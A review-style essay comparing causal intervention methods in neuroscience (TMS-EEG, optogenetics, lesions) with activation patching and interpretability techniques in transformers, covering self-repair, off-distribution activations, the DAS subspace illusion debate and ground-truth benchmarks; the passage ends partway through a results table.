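Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends a magnetic pulse through the skull to excite a patch of cortex, while electroencephalography (EEG) records the response from electrodes on the scalp. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, used the combination to measure how complex the brain's response is. Their perturbational complexity index takes four steps:

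1. Deliver the same pulse many times and average the recordings.
2. Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signals.
3. Make a table with a row for each part and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. Enter 1 where the pulse caused a significant response and 0 elsewhere.
4. Compress the table, as a computer compresses a file, and correct the compressed size for the overall share of 1s.

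The index is high only when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. If the response stays near the stimulated site, the table is mostly zeros, and if the whole cortex responds in unison, the rows repeat one another. The table compresses well in both cases, so the index is low.

In 32 healthy, awake people, the index ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. During dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. One person's results show why measuring the spread of the response isn't enough. The index was 0.51 when this person was awake and fell to 0.21 during sleep, when the same pulse caused a brief local response. A pulse nearly twice as strong then set off activity across the whole cortex, but the index was still 0.23. Casali and colleagues also tested 20 brain-injured patients, and warn that this is a small sample and that the index may be wrong if the pulse hits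 damaged cortex.

Spontaneous activity can look complex because of noise or common input, whereas the averaged response to a pulse mostly reflects what the pulse caused. Casali and colleagues note that Granger causality can increase when people lose consciousness under the anaesthetic propofol.

However, TMS has its own common-input problem. The pulse also stimulates the scalp, makes a loud click and twitches muscles, and these effects contaminate the later part of the response, according to *Investigation of Spatiotemporal Profiles of Single-Pulse TMS-Evoked Potentials with Active Stimulation*. Researchers can imitate the sensations with a sham pulse and subtract the response to it. This assumes that the responses to the sensations and to the direct brain stimulation add together. *Evoked EEG Responses to TMS Targeting Regions Outside the Primary Motor Cortex* notes that this assumption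 may be physiologically wrong, although an earlier experiment found no sign of an interaction in the EEG.

### Wiring and influence in a worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, could be more precise because they worked with a worm whose wiring diagram biologists had already mapped. They used light to activate single neurons, one every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to meet their strict statistical criterion.

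A signal can reach a neuron by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues couldn't compare these responses directly with a list of direct connections between neurons. They used the anatomy to simulate the whole network and predict how every neuron would respond. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the predictions were poor overall, with an R² below 0, which means they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements, without adding new connections, helped only a little.

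One reason is that neurons release molecules that drift to other neurons without passing along any wire. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, yet many neurons responded to it. Judging by the anatomy, three of these should not have responded. They responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that lack much of this signal. The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

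A transformer has nothing like the worm's drifting molecules. Everything passes through the residual stream by way of known weights, so a full simulation from the weights is the same as running the model. Influence can still differ greatly from a summary of the weights, such as the head-to-head connection strengths in *Transformer Connectomics*, and the worm results are a reason not to treat such a summary as a map of influence.

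To build a similar atlas for a language model, researchers could patch one component at a time and record the change in every later component as well as in the logits. This needs no extra forward passes, because the patched run already computes those activations. On a given prompt, patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads once would measure the effect of every head on every head in a later layer, which is 9,504 pairs. Path patching would need a separate run for each pair.

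These would be total effects, including all the indirect routes, as they are in the worm. In a linear system, a researcher can recover the direct effects by subtraction. In the three-region example, where A inhibits C directly but excites it through B, raising A by 1 raises B by 1/3 and leaves C unchanged. Raising B by 1 raises C by 3/2. The route through B should therefore have raised C by 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2, so A's direct influence must be −1/2 to cancel it. Randi and colleagues mention inferring direct connections this way but suspect their recordings are too noisy. A transformer has no noise, but its nonlinearity would make the subtraction inexact.

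The complexity index would be harder to apply to transformers. The noise in an EEG recording sets the threshold for a significant response, but in a transformer nearly every later component changes at least slightly after a patch. The researcher would have to choose a threshold, and the index would depend on that choice. The index also describes the state of a whole system, so researchers would learn little from it about what any one component does.

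### Removing components in combination

Stimulating or disabling one site at a time can't reveal interactions between sites. Neuroscientists have known this since experiments on cats in which one lesion disrupted a behaviour and a second lesion restored it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, reproduced the effect in a network of 19 neurons that they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They measured each neuron's importance with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the components in the set S are intact. For component i in a network of n components, the Shapley value is

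φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. This is the same as disabling everything, restoring the components one at a time in a random order, and averaging how much performance rises when i is restored.

Suppose a model gives the right answer (scored 1) only if component C and at least one of components A and B work. A and B could be two heads that copy a name, and C a head that determines which name they copy. The table shows how much the score increases as each component is restored.

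| Order of restoration | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Noising one component at a time would find only C, because A and B can each substitute for the other. Denoising one at a time would find nothing, because no component is sufficient alone. The Shapley value detects all three.

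The values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact system and the fully disabled one. This solves the problem that the effects of single components don't add up, but only for the whole system. A and B have a combined value of 1/3, yet removing both reduces the score from 1 to 0. To find the effect of removing a particular group, a researcher still has to remove it.

In the game-playing network, disabling neuron 0 alone hardly affected play, but cutting the connection by which it inhibited itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Neuron 0 represented the action "do nothing", and an input neuron kept exciting it. Without the self-inhibition, it overpowered the other actions and the player froze. Cutting the exciting input as well restored normal play. Disabling the whole neuron did little harm because the player could then no longer choose to do nothing.

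The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most influential and gave the exciting input a negative value, although cutting that input alone had made little difference. The weights were fixed, so neither learning nor healing could explain why the second lesion reversed the first one's effect. The same reversal could happen in a language model.

### What the average hides

In a two-player game with a component and the rest of the model as players, the component's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising effects. In the IOI circuit, name mover 9.9 has a noising effect of 0.294 and a denoising effect of 2.575, so its Shapley value is 1.43. S-inhibition head 8.6 has effects of 1.214 and −0.021, which average to 0.60. Both heads therefore count as important by this measure, although noising 9.9 has a small effect and denoising 8.6 has almost none.

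However, the average discards the interaction effect. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both an OR gate and an AND gate. To distinguish them, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculate the joint value of two components and subtract the value that each has when the other is disabled. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the OR gate, which indicates redundancy, and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the AND gate, which indicates that the output requires both inputs.

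*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out that a single number also can't show when a component contributes. Researchers could treat each head at each token position in a language model as a separate component, but this would make the number of components much larger.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the performance of every subset, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 random orders. For GPT-2 Small, that would take about 144,000 forward passes per prompt, compared with 144 for patching each head once. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If the gain from restoring a head varies between orders with a standard deviation of 1 logit, 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.03 logits, which would be precise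 enough for the name movers but not for the many heads with tiny effects.

Another shortcut is to merge components. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 areas and treats everything else as one extra region. Researchers could likewise analyse the 26 IOI heads separately and treat all the other heads as a 27th component, which would reduce the number of passes to about 27,000. These shortcuts still require running the model with dozens of heads replaced at once, which may put it in a state that no prompt would produce.

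### Sudden and permanent lesions

Disabling a part can also exaggerate its importance. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found this in rats and songbirds in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats performed far worse. But rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still do the task when first tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat that underwent both procedures showed the same contrast.

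In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls the timing of song. Silencing Nif with a drug reduced the song to something like a young bird's babbling, yet birds with Nif destroyed sang almost normally two days later. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC after destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and its pattern during song changed, but both recovered over the next few days, as did the song. The song probably returned because HVC adjusted to the loss of Nif's signals. In the team's simulations, neurons that adjust their own sensitivity to restore a normal level of activity could produce this recovery.

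Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish instructive areas, which supply information that a behaviour needs, from permissive areas, whose activity only keeps other areas working properly. Nif seems to be permissive for a song the bird has already learned. Sudden silencing can't separate the two roles. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, told Nature that such techniques may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. Scientific American reprinted the news article as *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*.

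Recovery after a permanent lesion is also ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that the missing area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have taken over. A takeover is less likely in the rats because they had no chance to practise between the lesion and the test.

Every patch in a language model is a sudden lesion, because the weights don't adjust during a forward pass. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt could be permissive. Setting its output to zero would disturb any later layers that rely on that vector, while replacing the output with its average would keep the constant part. Comparing the two results would therefore help to identify permissive heads. A closer parallel to the rat experiments would be to remove the head, briefly train the other components on text that doesn't involve the task,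 and test the model again. If the behaviour returned, the other components might only have needed to readjust, although training could also have built a replacement for the head.

### Every ablation is a dose

In the sleeping volunteer, a weak pulse and a strong one gave quite different results. Patching studies rarely vary the strength of the intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied it in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* to find out why other components seem to compensate when researchers remove one. They asked four language models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

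In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the answers to true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a core neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, they set the activation to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has its partner's value, which is ordinary activation patching.

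Any replacement value corresponds to some dose, but with the usual methods the researcher doesn't choose it. The invented activations below show how much the dose can vary between prompts.

| Activation on the prompt | Activation on its partner | Dose if set to zero | Dose if set to a dataset average of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | −20 | −5 |

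In the last row, the neuron's activation is nearly the same on both prompts, so setting it to zero changes it by many times the difference between them. Researchers who average over such prompts combine interventions of very different strengths.

### A straight line

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit (a neuron or another direction in the weights) contributed to the right answer at each dose. They chose the units in advance by looking in the weights for those that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. For each unit, they used this procedure:

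1. Run the prompt with the core at dose λ and record the score.
2. Run the partner prompt with the core shifted by the same amount towards or beyond the midpoint, and save the unit's activation.
3. Run the first prompt again with the core at dose λ and the unit's activation replaced by the saved one. The fall in the score is the unit's contribution, E.

Within the natural range, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

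E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how much that contribution changes with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it counteracts the signal. In patching terms, γ measures an interaction between the core and the unit.

Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for other units, because they favoured units with recognisable vocabulary when choosing which to test. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a unit's range.

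For one neuron in Mistral, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398, which gives the following contributions.

| Dose to the core | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.79 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.39 |
| −1 (partner's value) | about 0 |

In the intact model, this neuron makes the right answer less likely. When the researcher removes the core's signal, the neuron lowers the score by only half as much, so the ablation reduces the score by less than it otherwise would. The neuron counteracts the core all the time, and its effect shrinks after the ablation because there is less signal to counteract. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models might wrongly conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the damage.

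The straight line is the main evidence for this interpretation. The neuron's contribution changes in proportion to the core's signal, even at doses within the range that ordinary prompts produce. If the neuron were a backup that switched on after damage, its contribution should stay flat while the signal weakened and then rise once the signal fell below some level.

The weights also partly predict which units will respond. A unit's slope tends to be larger when the direction it reads more closely matches the direction the core writes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it predicts the unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope's size.

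### Does self-repair have one cause?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of a single task. Later components usually made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They identified two mechanisms. The first is the final layer normalisation, because removing a head can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. The second is a small set of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and do so less when the head is gone. They also discuss, more speculatively, whether self-repair arises because each layer refines the same running prediction.

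The dose law fits the second mechanism well, because those neurons are counterweights. It may also explain some of the variation between prompts, because the same ablation gives a different dose on each one. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They checked layer normalisation for three units and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in those units' contributions. But their intervention swaps a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does. They acknowledge that their check doesn't apply to deletion, so layer normalisation could still explain part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda observed.

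Standing opposition and a response to damage also differ less than the terms suggest, because a language model's weights are fixed during a forward pass. Any response to an ablation therefore follows from rules the model already had. This would be true even of a backup that switched on below some threshold. The new finding is that the response is gradual and nearly linear, so a researcher can predict it from a few measurements.

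The term "counterweight" can also mislead, because a unit with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer. One attention direction in Mistral has an own value of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083. It raises the score by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 when the core carries no signal, which is roughly what a backup would do.

Ahmad and colleagues state several limits. They studied one task, with the answer read from a single token, and don't know whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. Beyond a dose of −1 most responses level off, so the line doesn't apply to many zero ablations. The test at half doses shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They also don't know whether units contribute differently because their own activations change or because later components use their output differently.

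They tested the law on the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights. This supports their account of the backup name movers, but an ordinary knockout can't confirm it, because a knockout gives only two measurements and some line fits any two points. For example, removing the name movers raises the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31. If the removal counts as a dose of 0, a line with an own value of 0.31 and a slope of −0.26 fits perfectly. A third measurement, with the name movers at half strength, would begin to separate the explanations. The line predicts an effect of 0.18, while a head that switched on only after severe damage would still have an effect near 0.05.

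## When does an intervention put the model in a state it never reaches by itself?

Anyone who patches a model or stimulates a brain assumes that the system could have reached the altered state by itself. If it couldn't, the result may describe behaviour that never occurs in normal use. An off-distribution activation is an internal state that an intervention produces but no ordinary input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that researchers often leave the assumption that the state is reachable untested, even though some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15.

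### Real values in unreal combinations

Patching can produce an activation the model never reaches by itself, even when the replacement value comes from a real prompt. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and ordinary prompts produce exactly the points in a disc of radius r around zero. One prompt gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If a researcher combines the first number from one prompt with the second number from the other, the result is (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc is. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates can move an activation outside the natural region whatever the region's shape, unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others.

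The outputs of different components can conflict in the same way. Suppose a researcher patches one of the IOI circuit's four S-inhibition heads with its output from a sentence where the names swap places. The patched head then steers attention away from one name, while the other three heads steer attention away from the second name. Each head's output is natural, but ordinary sentences probably seldom produce such a conflict among the four.

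Grant and colleagues measured the shift for three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of activations.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in an activation to copy from one prompt to another so that the output changes as intended.

In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods.

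### Harmless and pernicious shifts

A shift is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. When the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any shift v in the null space of W (meaning Wv = 0) leaves the result unchanged. A shift can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number, as when it changes 5 to 2. A shift that leaves the output unchanged may still alter the layers in between, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

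A pernicious shift opens a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues build a small network that decides between classes A and B by adding up three units, where a positive total means A. Each class has two natural states. Adding the average difference between the classes to either B state changes the answer to A.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
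| A, first natural state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second natural state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either natural state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch to the first B state works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Someone who looked only at the answer would think the patch used the normal route.

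Grant and colleagues then move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The total falls to 0, which they take as confirmation that the shift caused the effect. This test is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is the exact average of the two natural A states, and the network never reaches that state either. Averages of real activations can therefore be off-distribution. The same correction also brings the total for the second patched state to 0, even though that state's effect ran through unit 1, a normal route.

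Some pernicious shifts are visible only in certain contexts. An extended version of the network has a third class, C, and its answer also depends on a number from the context. With the first B state patched, the answer is A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. No natural state gives C when the number is below 1, so the patched answer is abnormal between 0.75 and 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

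### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for directions because a model may represent a concept as a direction across many neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can find a direction that seems to carry a concept, even in a component that plays no part in the task.

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 0 on one prompt and 1 on another, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first disconnected and one like the second dormant. Patching along a direction copies only the part of the activation that lies along it. The table shows the result of patching from the second prompt into the first when the output equals the second number.

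| What the researcher patches | New activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The disconnected direction | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant direction | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal between them | (½, ½) | ½ |

The value along the diagonal differs between the prompts because of the disconnected number, and it affects the output because of the dormant number. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the disconnected number to change the dormant one.

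Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. They used pairs of IOI sentences that differ only in which name comes first, and applied DAS to the MLP in layer 8. This MLP comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. For comparison, they applied DAS to the residual stream after the same layer. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

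| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

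The null part of a direction is the part that has no effect on the next step. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues defined the null part as whatever doesn't affect the name movers' queries. Removing the null part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. They therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

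They considered whether the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found one, and its effect was stronger.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They consider these directions ordinary facts about a network's geometry, and they showed that the null-part test can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. Their example is a network from the original paper that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries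 the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction of the third number has a large null part, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch raises the output only to 1.8.

Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. The logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that halves the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. They had also tested their IOI directions on new names and sentence templates. Their second experiment, on factual recall, is more open to criticism because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts.

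The reply shows that the null-part test is unreliable by itself, but it doesn't explain away the result for the whole MLP, whose natural change between the two prompts slightly favours the right name. That result seems the better guide to what the MLP normally does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of the whole activation, because copying the whole activation requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, one diagonal moves the output by ½, the other moves it by −½, and the whole activation moves it by 0.

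Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a direction trained with DAS to patching the whole activation at 18,221 locations in six small models, where a location is one part of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead of rewarding a larger one, most of the excess disappeared.

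They don't claim to settle the dispute. A large effect doesn't identify an illusion, because patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

### The same problem in the brain

Neuroscientists face a cruder version of this problem because an electrode drives many neurons at once. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, use "intrinsic manifold" for the activity patterns that occur during a task, and distinguish perturbations that stay on it from those that leave it. They compare the experimenter to a Martian studying a clock, who would learn little by moving its atoms at random but would learn what a cogwheel does by turning it.

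Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes of light. When researchers stimulated single colour-sensitive cells in the retina, people reported many colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest that scientists who began with such experiments might have missed that colour vision relies on three types of cell.

They consider a negative result from an off-manifold perturbation among the least informative. In mice, silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain didn't disrupt the activity that prepares a movement, but silencing both sides did, because the two sides normally work together and one can compensate for the other. A positive result can still be useful, because it may show that the behaviour doesn't depend on the dimensions in which the perturbation was unnatural.

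Jazayeri and Afraz also point out that a perturbation can be natural for some neurons and unnatural for the brain as a whole, because controlling a group of neurons breaks its usual correlations with the rest. Every patch of a single model component breaks such correlations too, so the problem cannot be avoided entirely. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulation within the manifold as an emerging challenge. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* adds that natural activity moves along the manifold in particular directions, so a perturbation could produce a natural pattern that doesn't naturally follow from the activity before it. Similarly, a patched activation that some other prompt would produce doesn't follow from the earlier layers of the current run.

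### Remedies and their limits

Resampling activations from real prompts keeps the patched component within its natural range but doesn't make its combination with the rest of the run natural. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream at two words of a film review in Pythia-410M. In two layers, this moved the answer about 20% further than changing the whole prompt did. Patching every position in a layer avoids mixing activations from two prompts, but it reproduces the other prompt's output and doesn't show what individual parts do.

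A smaller change usually stays closer to natural activations, but size isn't all that matters. In the two-number example, the diagonal patch moves the activation by 0.71, less than the natural change of 1, and still activates the dormant number. Small changes may also miss real influences. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull slightly altered activations back to natural ones, and that larger changes work by pushing activations into a different basin.

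Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and work on it suggests two refinements. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales the vector to the size of the natural difference between two prompts. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that moving activations in a straight line pushes predictions far from the target, and that predictions stay closer when the activations follow the curve on which natural activations lie.

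Grant and colleagues add an auxiliary loss to DAS training. It penalises patched activations for their distance from the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the relevant variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the shift from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training data.

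The penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful shifts, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift may still open a hidden pathway. The researcher must also know which variables to match. The target is an average, so it may itself be a state the model never reaches, like the average of the two A states.

**Flagging distant activations.** *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of its tools measures how far a patched activation is from natural ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the distance from the average by the natural variation in that direction. The tool labels a distant activation harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if the effect is large.

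These labels are only a rough guide. An intervention with a small effect in one context may cause a change in another, and a large effect may come from the normal route even when the shift is harmless. The distance can also be misleading. If natural activations are always −1 or 1, equally often, their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. An activation of 0 then has a distance of 0, although no prompt produces it, while every natural activation has a distance of 1. This check is not among the experiments Nadaf lists as having validated the software.

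### What observation avoids, and what it costs

Granger causality, transfer entropy and other observational measures use only states the model reached on ordinary prompts, so they can't produce off-distribution activations, but they also can't rule out common input. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that intervention studies have a similar limit, because they establish only the effects of the variable the experimenter sets. If patching one head changes both a later head and the answer, then the first head influences both, but the link between the later head and the answer is still only a correlation.

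Observation provides the least evidence in the same cases where patching creates the most unusual states. Suppose two heads are each either on or off, and they agree on 9,900 of 10,000 prompts. With observation alone, only the other 100 prompts can help show which head drives the answer. Flipping one head's state on every prompt would provide far more evidence, but on 9,900 prompts it would create a disagreement that the model rarely produces by itself.

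## How can competing methods be tested against a known answer?

Researchers using observational methods can mistake a shared input for influence, and interventions can produce states that never occur naturally. Researchers can find out how much these errors matter in practice by running competing methods on a system whose connections they already know and counting the mistakes. Neuroscientists have done this with simulated brain scans and a computer chip, and interpretability researchers do it with transformers built to contain a particular circuit.

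### Simulated brain scans

Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, simulated scans of brain networks and tested which methods could recover the connections. Oxford's FMRIB Analysis Group published the data as *NetSim*, which covers 28 conditions, with 50 simulated people in the example given. Partial correlation and several other methods were good at detecting that two regions were connected. Finding the direction was harder. Methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly, and the most successful method was Patel's τ, which ignores time order.

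The simulator's settings help explain why lags were so uninformative. Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, report that one region affected another after about 50 milliseconds, but the simulated scanner took only one image every three seconds. The delay of the blood response also varied between regions, with a standard deviation of half a second, ten times the lag the methods needed to detect.

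Sanchez-Romero and colleagues ran a new test with the same simulator, using networks with feedback. Several methods got more than 80% of their reported directions right, averaged over all the simulations. The Granger methods found most of the real connections but often reported a one-way connection as two-way. The best methods, two of which the team had designed, rely on non-Gaussian structure in the signals, much of which Smith's filtering had removed. The new test used a gentler filter and joined ten scans into a series of 5,000 time points, compared with 200 in one of Smith's scans, so the results did not improve only because the methods were better.

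A method can also have high precision but miss most of the real connections. On a network of 91 regions and 1,615 connections taken from macaque anatomy, 99% of the directions one method reported were correct, but it found only 2% of the real ones.

No simulator is neutral between methods, either. Smith and colleagues generated their data with the equations of dynamic causal modelling, which makes it hard to compare that method fairly with the others, as Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*.

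### A microprocessor as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They knew the chip's complete wiring and could read or change the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. The "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated processor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Each of these performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games needed, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor"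 because only Donkey Kong fails without it.

Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality to the average activity in each of five areas of the chip. The results correctly showed that the registers (small stores of data) affect the accumulator (another store) and that the instruction decoders affect the status bits. But they also showed influence between two independent parts of the decoder, and for the game Pitfall they did not show the accumulator's influence on the registers.

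Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalising from the chip to brains, which are slower, far more parallel and products of evolution. But they argue that the chip should have been the easier case, because it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor. They also acknowledge that starting a game uses many functions at once, and that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

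The study's standard was whether the results amounted to an understanding of the chip, so it gives no overall score. It also doesn't show that lesions are useless in a language model. Activation patching usually compares two prompts that differ in one respect, which partly isolates a single function.

### Transformers with a known circuit

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every component does. InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Researchers can score a method on these models by counting the connections it misses and the ones it reports falsely.

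Yin and colleagues compared their regression, which uses only recordings, with edge attribution patching (EAP) on 17 InterpBench cases. EAP applies the gradient approximation to connections. They also tested EAP-IG, which improves the approximation by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts.

| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on recordings | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
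| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
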